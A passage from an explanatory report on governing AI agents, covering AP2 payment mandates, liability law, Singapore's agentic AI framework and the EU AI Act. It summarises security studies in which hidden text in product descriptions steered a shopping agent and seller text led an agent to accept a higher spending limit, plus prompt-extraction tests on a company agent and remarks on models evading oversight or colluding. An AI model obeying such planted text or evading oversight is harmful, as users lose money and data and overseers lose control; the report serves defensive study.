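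| AP2 | Only that it holds the right key | Yes, for the signed limits or cart | Yes, by the cart's hash |

The schemes are therefore partly complementary. A shop could use Visa's signature to decide whether to deal with the agent, and then ask for an AP2 mandate before selling it the shoes. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International were working to make their protocols compatible, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

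### Standards work and adoption

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which announced two working groups on April 28, 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). One group covers how agents authenticate and receive authority. According to the FIDO Alliance, the group's chairs are from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and one of its vice-chairs is from Amazon, which was suing Perplexity at the time. The other group covers payments, and its chairs are from Mastercard and Visa.

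AP2 is not yet a FIDO standard. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as initial contributions that the payments group will evaluate and develop further.

EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, has also released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the companies in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized, which shops, banks and networks do not routinely exchange today. A bank that receives Dana's complaint may therefore never have seen her mandate.

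People are shopping through agents. Meta told investors in October 2026 that 10 million people in the United States had downloaded Muse in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use and that purchases averaged more than $200. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports these figures and adds that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July. None of this shows how many purchases carried a signed mandate. According to Amazon, Muse did not even identify itself while browsing, so sales through agents can grow quickly without signed mandates.

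### Security tests of AP2

A valid mandate can fail to protect a user if it is reused. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AP2's first version. An attacker might copy a mandate from a log, or an honest agent might resend one because the first reply was slow.

The researchers, who work at eBay, built a simulated payment service with two alternative checkers. The basic one verified the mandate's signature and expiry date. The stricter one also checked that the mandate belonged to this task, agent and shop, and recorded a one-time number so that nobody could use the mandate twice. The basic checker stopped none of the attacks, while the stricter one stopped all of them and rejected no legitimate requests. The stricter checker took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second.

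The zero is not very surprising, because the basic checker had no way to detect a repeated mandate. The remedy adds little overhead, but it needs both a one-time number to detect a second use and a check that the mandate has gone to the right shop. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse.

Another weakness is that an agent can be manipulated before anybody signs. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. It never did so in ten trials without the hidden text. In ten more trials, a malicious user tried to obtain another customer's data and succeeded twice.

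With so few trials, the true rate for the data leak could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The ranking result is clearer, but the user was present in this design and would still have had to approve the cart. The study did not measure how many people would have noticed the poor choice.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest analysis of AP2 and covers version 0.2. It catalogues 48 threats and rates eight as high in at least one type of system. No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so Aviv, Gandh and colleagues built their own test system and demonstrated all eight threats on it.

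In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for at most $50 but ended up approving a mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone, although the signatures were all valid. The seller's text presented the extra $30 as a routine margin, and the part of the agent that should have rejected this explanation accepted it. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when there is no limit on the payee, and reject a maximum above the one the user gave.

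Their ratings measure potential severity before any extra protection, not how often attacks happen. Small differences in judgment can also change a rating. The threat of misleading an agent before the user signs scored 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0. Scoring one of its ten agent-related factors half a point lower would have reduced the result to 6.9, a medium rating. Repeated use of a mandate remained on the list for version 0.2, but with a medium rating.

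AP2's documentation argues that limits cap the damage even when an agent chooses badly. This is true if the limits are the ones the user intended. The camera buyer's loss was capped at $80, but she had meant to risk no more than $50.

Reducing this risk requires testing the agent itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that US federal bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. The paper proposes a profile for each deployed agent that states where it may act, which actions it may take, how independently and under which controls. The institution or an outside assessor would then test those claims, and a new model could void the profile. This testing would supplement access control.

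### US and EU rules on unauthorized payments

AP2 supplies evidence to banks, card networks and courts, which decide who pays when something goes wrong. They apply rules that legislators wrote mainly with people in mind.

For US credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit. Dana authorized the agent to buy the trail shoes, so that purchase does not qualify. She has a stronger claim for the $140 pair, but she would probably have to return the shoes, since keeping them would be a benefit.

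The statute also refers to use by a "person". In the Perplexity case, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as a tool the user acted through. If a court took the same view of a card payment, the $140 purchase might count as Dana's own use of her card, and the protection might not apply.

US debit cards fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, whose rules could leave Dana worse off. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives someone her card and permission to use it is fully liable for transfers that exceed that permission, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. It is unclear whether giving an agent a token limited to one purchase counts as giving it her card. A signed limit that the bank received would at least help Dana argue that it does not.

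Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. A mandate with a limit of $119.99 would be strong evidence that Dana had not consented to $140.

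The Directive is less suited to purchases made while the user is absent. Online payments often require strong authentication linked to a specific amount and payee, but Dana approved a range of amounts and two possible shops. If she receives the wrong pair, EU consumer law may help her more than payment law, because she can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. She might then lose only the return postage.

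### Agency law and "electronic agents"

Agency law governs people who act for others. Dana would be bound by a human assistant's purchase of the $140 pair if her own words or conduct had led the shop to believe that the assistant was allowed to spend that much, or if she accepted the purchase afterwards. Otherwise, the assistant could be liable to the shop for claiming authority that did not exist.

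An open mandate would help Dana here if the shop had read its payment limit of "at most $119.99", because the shop could then hardly say that she led it to expect more. A shop that received only her card number might reasonably assume there was no limit. The payment limit goes to the wallet and the payment companies, but AP2 does not require the shop to see it.

The comparison fails when somebody has to pay for a loss, because software has no money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, says that a program cannot be a legal agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. Under this approach, Dana bears the loss first and can then try to recover it from the agent's provider, either under their contract or under product-liability law.

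The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds, and a signed mandate is useful evidence of that.

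The Uniform Act also lets a person undo some mistakes, such as ordering 11 pairs instead of one from an automated shop that gave no chance to correct the error. That rule covers a person's mistake in dealing with somebody else's program, but not a mistake by Dana's own agent.

| What went wrong | What AP2's evidence would show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used Dana's card through another agent | No valid mandate from Dana | The bank or the shop, under ordinary fraud rules |
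| The agent paid $140 despite the limit | The charge exceeds the signed limit | Unsettled in the US; the bank first in the EU |
| The agent bought the wrong pair within the limit | Everything matches | Dana, unless she can return the shoes or claim from the provider |
| Hidden text led the agent to a poor choice within the limit | Everything matches | Dana at first; the final split is unsettled |

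The last two losses are the most specific to agents, and the mandates do the least to settle who bears them. If the hidden text came from the seller, Dana may have a claim for deception, but she has to discover the text first. Aviv and colleagues warn that on a marketplace, the signed record may name only the marketplace and not the seller. If an outsider planted the text in a product review, the seller, the marketplace and the agent's provider could each argue that one of the others should have caught it.

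### Why payments moved first

Payment companies started with advantages that NIST and the IETF lack. A card network already connects Dana's bank with a shop she has never visited, through contracts that both have accepted, so it can give strangers a reason to trust each other. Networks can also change their rules for every member, and they have procedures for deciding disputes and returning money.

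A purchase is also unusually easy to describe. Companies agree on what an amount, a currency and a payee are, so a computer can check them against limits. There is no comparable shared vocabulary for an instruction such as "keep the accountant up to date". Every participant also earns money when a purchase goes through, whereas better audit records mainly add costs until something goes wrong.

This lead is clearer in specifications than in use. In August 2026, almost a year after the launch, Aviv and colleagues still had no complete public deployment to test.

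The method could also work outside payments. AP2's documentation allows new types of mandate. A mandate for email could fix the recipient and the attachment, much as OAuth's rich authorization requests can, and a hospital could require a mandate tied to one patient and one prescription.

The dispute procedures are much harder to transfer, because they work by sending money back. Even some payments cannot be reversed this way. AP2 already has an example that uses stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, and its roadmap includes instant bank transfers. A mandate can prove that such a payment broke the user's limit, but it cannot force the recipient to return the money. For irreversible payments, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Provable Authority* that a person approve the exact transaction first.

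Other mistakes can't be undone with a refund. If Dana's assistant sends the firm's customer list to the wrong person, a signed mandate may settle who was at fault, but the recipient still has the list. The $119.99 limit caps the loss from a bad purchase in advance, but permission to send files has no equivalent limit, because the harm from a leaked file depends on what is in it and who receives it.

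## Singapore's governance framework for AI agents

Card networks can impose rules for agents on all their member banks, but nobody sets such rules for Dana's office assistant. Her firm therefore has to decide what the assistant may do, who supervises it and how to test it. Singapore's government has written guidance for organisations in this position. The main document is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's telecoms and media industries.

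Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the framework in Davos on January 22, 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, presented it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from May 20 and was updated on June 5.

Like NIST's guidance, the framework is voluntary. IMDA recommends agent identities, narrow permissions and logs, but it does not treat them as a substitute for evaluation, and it recommends more testing than a model's developer could do alone.

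### The four parts

IMDA's advice is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds them or buys them. The framework has four parts:

- Limit the risks in advance. The organisation chooses tasks that suit an agent, then restricts the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan its own work.
- Make people accountable. It divides responsibilities among managers, product teams, security staff and users, settles suppliers' obligations in contracts, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
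- Use technical controls. It builds safeguards into the system, tests the agent, releases it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
- Inform users. It tells people that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it fails. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the job when the agent is unavailable.

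IMDA prefers fixed limits to instructions where possible. For example, a firm that doesn't want its assistant to search the web should block the search tool, because the model might not follow an instruction to avoid it.

### Identity and delegated permissions

IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link this identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It should also record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person, and issue and track all identities from one central system.

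Permissions should be narrow, last only for a set time or session, and be non-transferable by default. As a "rule of thumb", users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The organisation should keep a clear record of each delegation.

Under these rules, Dana's assistant could not open a payroll file that Dana cannot open. It also could not copy its email permission to a sub-agent, but it could ask the firm's authorization server for a separate, narrower token, as RFC 8693 allows. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions does not suit some services, such as Hardt's flight-booking service, which needs permission to charge cards, a permission the traveller never had.

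Linking an agent to a supervising agent is the weakest of the three options, because an investigator who follows the link finds another program. The organisation still has to make sure the chain ends with a person or department.

IMDA describes these as interim practices. It acknowledges that most authorization systems use fixed permissions, while the permissions an agent needs change with the task. Authentication systems usually assume a single individual, so they are poorly suited to an agent that serves several people with different permissions or creates its own sub-agents. IMDA mentions OAuth and other technologies that may help but does not choose a protocol, so two companies could both follow the framework and still be unable to verify each other's agents.

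### Human approval

IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own thresholds. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, the agent should not be able to proceed.

The examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. If taken literally, this would require Dana to approve every email, which would encourage the habitual clicking that NIST's specialists warned about. IMDA recognises this danger, and in version 1.5 it suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving everything.

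The rejection rate is a poor measure when harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example, one of Dana's thousand monthly requests was harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject 0.1 percent of them and a careless reviewer would reject none, so the firm could hardly tell the two apart. It would learn more by planting a few harmful requests and counting how many Dana caught.

### Logs

An organisation should decide what to log according to what the logs are for, such as stopping an agent in time or finding the cause of a failure, and prioritise risky actions such as payments and database changes. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. IMDA also recommends automatic alerts, for instance when an agent tries to open something it has no permission to use.

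The framework does not set a retention period or common format for logs, or recommend that an outside party hold a copy. Dana's firm could follow the advice by keeping a log on its own servers. By Kühlewind and Birkholz's reasoning, that log would help with monitoring but could not by itself provide non-repudiation.

In one of the framework's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential, much like an AP2 mandate, that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it, and records each step in a log that nobody can secretly alter.

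### Testing the model and testing the whole agent

A test of a model covers only the trained model, while a test of an agent also covers its tools, data, permissions and safeguards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute explains the difference in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). The same weakness that leads a model to invent a historical fact might lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can issue refunds, it might pay the wrong amount, or tell a customer that it has sent money when it hasn't.

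| | Test of the model | Test of the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Does the model invent facts? | Does the agent refund the right amount and stay within its limit? |
| What the tester needs | The model and a set of questions | The firm's tools, policies and access rules, or realistic copies |
| Changes that can make the result outdated | A new model | A new model, tool, permission or source of data |
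| Use of the result | Comparing models | Deciding whether this agent is ready for this job |

IMDA recommends testing an agent before deployment to check whether it completes its task, follows the organisation's policies, asks for approval when it should, and uses the right tools with the right permissions. It advises testers to examine every step as well as the result, test agents both separately and together, and repeat the tests because an agent can respond differently to the same request.

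A trial by Google and several Singapore agencies shows why the steps matter. The agent operated a computer to help people apply for social assistance, and in many cases it included personal details the application did not need. A tester who checked only whether the agent completed the form would have missed this. The agent's written reasoning sometimes described the details as relevant, or reflected an assumption that it had to include all the information it had.

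How testers should check an agent's steps depends on the task. If the agent must follow a fixed procedure, Singapore AISI suggests checking the order in which it used its tools. For a more open task, that check would wrongly fail an agent that reached the right result by another route, so testers should check milestones instead, such as whether the agent updated a file correctly. They should also compare what the agent did with what it claimed to have done.

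IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually, and monitoring them continuously and testing them again after deployment. A new model should trigger a review, possibly a full one. This would cover the overnight replacement of the model behind Dana's assistant, if the firm found out about it.

IMDA explicitly keeps existing methods for testing software and language models, and adds permissions to the things to be tested. But its lists of what to test do not include dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. Few companies that deploy an office assistant could test for those, so the framework still depends on somebody testing the model before it reaches them.

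### Testing a property company's agent

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers questions from business data. CDL's main concern was that the agent would reveal data to someone who was not allowed to see it. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested for this with 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four business areas.

The testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those that authorized users received. They also showed the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions, to see whether it would correct them or fill in the missing parts.

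Each part of IMDA's framework bears on this agent:

- To limit the risk, CDL's database could check the employee's permission before it releases anything. The model cannot reveal a hotel's revenue if it never receives the figure.
- To make people accountable, CDL could name somebody to maintain each area's access list and somebody to respond to leaks.
- Among the technical controls, the log should show which employee the agent was serving. Otherwise it would show only that the agent had read hotel data, which is part of its job.
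- To inform users, CDL could explain what data the agent may use for them and where to report an answer they should not have received.

A standard test of the model could not have found such a leak, because CDL's access rules are not part of the model. However, the attempt with the hidden instructions exploits the model's tendency to be helpful, so a new model could produce a different result even if CDL kept the same permissions.

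Testers also need enough trials to catch rare leaks. If an agent leaked in one conversation out of a hundred, testers who held one conversation for each of the 28 combinations would have at least a 75 percent chance of finding nothing. With 300 conversations on forbidden subjects, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. IMDA's summary of the case describes the method but doesn't give the number of leaks, so it is better evidence of how to test an agent than of how well CDL's agent performed.

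### Revisions and evidence of use

More than 60 companies commented on the first version. In version 1.5, IMDA added material on risks from groups of agents, ways to check that human reviewers are paying attention, advice on managing changes, and 15 case studies from companies and government bodies.

The case studies show that organisations already use many of these methods, but they do not show that the framework led them to do so. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began giving its developers coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework's first version appeared. It started with its own staff and less critical systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. The organisations volunteered their examples, so they may be more careful than most. IMDA does not report how many other organisations follow the framework.

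On October 14, 2026, nine months after Singapore published its advice on identity and permissions, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents that builds on the framework. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it opens, whether it respects its permissions, and whether its safeguards work (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others.

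The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, is working with banks and AI companies on a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). GovTech is building a register of the government's own agents and the officers responsible for them.

### Voluntary rules and private judgement

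Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*), but the law does not require them to follow the framework. In May, Sylvia Lim, a Member of Parliament, asked how the government would ensure accountability for agents that deal with the public when no rule explicitly requires disclosure, and what would lead it to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). In August, Cai Yinzhou, also an MP, asked what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy agents (MDDI, 2026).

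Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in October that existing guidelines and regulations, including those on incident reporting, already apply to agents, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Teo had said a day earlier that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on further guidance for agents. The EU, by contrast, has already passed binding duties for some AI systems.

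The framework also relies heavily on each organisation's judgement of its own risks. One of its case studies shows how debatable that judgement can be. Dayos, a business software company, sorts IT requests into three groups. An agent handles 60 percent of the requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent and does not handle the riskiest 10 percent. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated decisions every two weeks.

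Dayos counts the automated group as fully reversible. But if an impostor obtains a password reset, Dayos can lock the account again but cannot take back what the impostor has read. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal, but an impostor would confirm it too. Another company could reasonably require an engineer's approval for password resets and follow the framework just as closely.

Leaving such choices to organisations makes sense because a rule strict enough for payments would be excessive for an agent that summarises meetings. Singapore AISI acknowledges that no universal pass mark exists. It suggests that testers list the failures they will not accept at all, and otherwise compare the agent with its earlier versions, similar systems or people doing the same work. A regulator could turn the first suggestion into a rule by listing unacceptable failures for each sector.

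### Agents from other companies

IMDA has much less advice for an organisation that deals with somebody else's agent. It recommends asking suppliers for information, logs and separate credentials for each agent, and using contracts to settle who is responsible for what. These measures would help Dana's firm with an agent it rents, but not with a customer's personal agent, which NIST's project also leaves out.

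IMDA acknowledges that testing becomes harder when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if one organisation cannot inspect the other's system. The drug company MSD, another of the case studies, mostly avoids this problem by confining the agents in its suppliers' software to that software by default. This precaution is sensible but gives up some of the benefit of agents that can work across several systems.

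The gap also exists outside Singapore. In a report that grew out of an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, testing before deployment and resistance to attack. They found that practices for multi-agent systems and the supply chains behind them were among the least mature.

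On November 4, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where parties could verify an agent's identity and what it is authorized to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government supported the aim and would assess whether a registry might eventually be needed, AsiaOne reported. For now, IMDA is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into internet addresses, could also identify agents.

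The Domain Name System already works across borders, whereas a Singapore registry would be of little use for an unregistered foreign agent. But neither a domain name nor a Web Bot Auth signature would show a shop what Dana had allowed her agent to do.

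## The EU AI Act applied to agents

Singapore recommends that companies log what their agents do. The European Union will require such logs, but only for agents with certain uses. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on companies that develop large models and on companies that build or use systems based on them. The Act requires both model evaluation and records of use, which is fairly good evidence that governments are adding record-keeping to model evaluation. But a company can offer an agent that shops, books travel and sends emails without having to log its actions under the Act.

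### Duties for models and duties for systems

The provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, must document it, tell developers who build on it about its abilities and limits, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply regardless of what the model is used for.

Providers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models. The provider must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

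A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Providers who follow it evaluate a model with the kind of tools it will have in use, which makes the tests more like real agent use. The code also lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to evaluate, according to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

Under the EU AI Act, the duties for AI systems depend mainly on how the system is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. It also defines some systems as "high-risk". Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its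 risks, test it, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether it meets the requirements before selling it. For most other systems, the Act requires only disclosure.

The Act has no category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of a system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. An agent typically contains such a model and counts as a system, so both sets of rules apply. If one company builds Dana's office assistant on another company's model, the company that built the assistant has the system duties and the model's provider has the model duties. A model's level of autonomy and use of tools can also influence whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk.

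The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has asked for bids to help evaluate agents' safety and security. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, uses the phrase "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are qualified to assess. The entry covers technologies "not covered by other codes". Systems based on general-purpose models have their own code, so it is unclear which agents this entry is for.

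### What a log must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, lists purposes instead of contents. The logs must record events that are relevant to:

- finding situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially;
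- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The logs of every other high-risk system must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

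Article 19 requires providers to keep whichever of these logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

None of these articles requires the log to be tamper-evident or held by an outside party, so a company can comply with a log that does not provide non-repudiation.

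### Human oversight and disclosure

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The overseer should understand the system's limits and be able to reject or reverse its output, or stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which resembles the habitual clicking that NIST's specialists warned about.

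Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the right kind of oversight depends on the provider's risk assessment, so a person does not have to approve every action. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough for some, but not for irreversible actions that would leave an unacceptable risk. They also argue that oversight should rely on limits outside the model, because training may have rewarded the model for evading oversight, whatever its instructions.

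Article 50 applies to many more agents. If a system is intended to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a way that software can detect. In July the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these duties, intended to make systems "such as chatbots and AI agents" more transparent.

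Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty to inform people also covers people other than the user, such as someone who receives an agent's email. This seems right if the agent handles the correspondence itself. If Dana reads and edits the assistant's draft before sending it, it is less clear that the accountant is interacting directly with the AI.

### Application dates and unfinished standards

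The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most banned practices | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
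| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 follow the last two dates, so no company yet has to keep logs under the Act.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Article 12 lists little that logs must contain, so these standards will probably determine what most logs contain. The draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the draft prEN ISO/IEC 24970 covers recording events in more detail.

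According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18229-1 was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not gone out for public comment. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year and had agreed to skip some usual steps. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the articles that cover logging, oversight and deployers' duties. Those guidelines could explain how the articles apply to agents.

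Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2027. If a company puts a system on the market before the rules apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent's exemption could depend on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant design change, which the amendments do not specify. If it does not count, a recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could run on much newer models for years without the logging duty.

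### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose Dana's firm is in the EU and buys an agent to help hire a bookkeeper. The agent reads 200 applications, ranks them, arranges interviews and drafts rejections. The uses listed in Annex III include screening and ranking applicants.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a listed use does not automatically make a system high-risk. A tool that only finds free interview slots might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so an agent that ranks them by their work history would not qualify.

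From December 2, 2027, the agent's provider must meet all the duties for high-risk systems, including testing the agent's accuracy and checking its data for bias. The provider can assess its own compliance because the Act currently limits outside certification under Annex III to biometric systems. Dana's firm must follow the provider's instructions, appoint a competent overseer, keep the logs it controls, and tell applicants that it is using the agent. An applicant seriously affected by the decision can ask the firm to explain the agent's role in it.

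A useful log of one rejection might look like this:

```
10:42  application 114   score 41, cut-off 60   model 3.2   rejection drafted
11:05  application 114   reviewer K. Meyer      approved    rejection sent
```

The score and the model version would help the provider notice, for instance, if a new model had started to reject more women, so they serve the purposes in Article 12, although the article does not mention them. It is less certain that the article covers the reviewer's name, because the Act explicitly requires biometric systems to log who verified a match but has no such rule for recruitment systems.

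Suppose the firm rejects the applicant on February 1, 2028, and keeps its logs for the six-month minimum. It may have deleted them by the time she brings a discrimination claim in September. The Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so she could argue that logs from a recruiting system should be kept longer.

Until December 2027, an applicant has to rely mostly on other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts important decisions made solely by a machine, and discrimination law applies whether or not an employer uses AI.

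### An agent that shops and books travel

Suppose Dana asks her personal agent to arrange four nights in Lisbon for at most €900. The agent reads her calendar, enters her passport number on an airline's website, pays for a flight, emails a hotel and cancels a dentist's appointment that clashes with the trip.

Neither travel nor shopping is in Annex III, so the agent is not high-risk. Dana is not a deployer, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If her firm used the same agent for business trips, the firm would be a deployer, but Article 26 still would not apply.

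| Duty under the Act | Recruitment agent | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the underlying model | Yes, if it poses systemic risk | Yes, if it poses systemic risk |
| Tests of the whole agent before sale | Yes | No |
| Automatic logs | Yes | No |
| Keeping logs for six months | Yes | No |
| Human oversight | Yes | No |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Yes, and applicants must know the firm uses it | Yes, if it interacts directly with people |

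The Act classifies systems mainly by whose rights and interests they affect, and much less by how many things they can do. The travel agent can spend money, disclose personal data and cancel appointments. A recruitment tool that can only produce a score would still face far stricter rules, because a rejected job application can harm someone more than an overpriced hotel room.

This is a reasonable way to protect people from unfair decisions. It works less well against hijacking, where an attacker could use the agent's access to Dana's email and card for something unrelated to travel. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed there, so adding shopping or travel as an area would probably require legislation.

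The provider may well keep logs anyway, to fix errors and answer complaints. But it can decide what they contain, how long to keep them and whether Dana can see them.

### Agents from several companies

In October 2025, a European committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, called existing EU rules insufficient for agentic AI in a brief that ACM announced in *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published a report that year matching possible safeguards for agents to the Act's articles. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, one of its researchers explained that responsibility is spread along the supply chain but falls particularly on model providers, because they have the most expertise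 and resources.

Chains of agents make it harder to divide that responsibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that audit rules, including the Act's, assume one application and one transaction, whereas a chain leaves its evidence in several companies' logs.

Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this. If the recruitment agent uses another company's agent to check references, the recruitment agent's provider must have a written agreement with that company covering the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its own duties. The provider could use the agreement to demand logs. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

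But if the reference checker calls a third company's translation agent, the recruitment provider may have no contract with that company. It also cannot sign agreements in advance with services that its agent discovers while working. In the earlier example of the cheap flight that became a business-class ticket, Article 25 would not help Dana, because none of the three agents was high-risk.

Agents can also cause harm by interacting, even if each one behaves acceptably by itself. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the code of practice for recognising this risk without giving guidance on how to reduce it or whether model providers are responsible for it. The code's evaluations can test whether a model tends to collude with copies of itself, but not how it will behave with unfamiliar agents, because its provider doesn't know which ones it will meet.

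### General-purpose agents with changing uses

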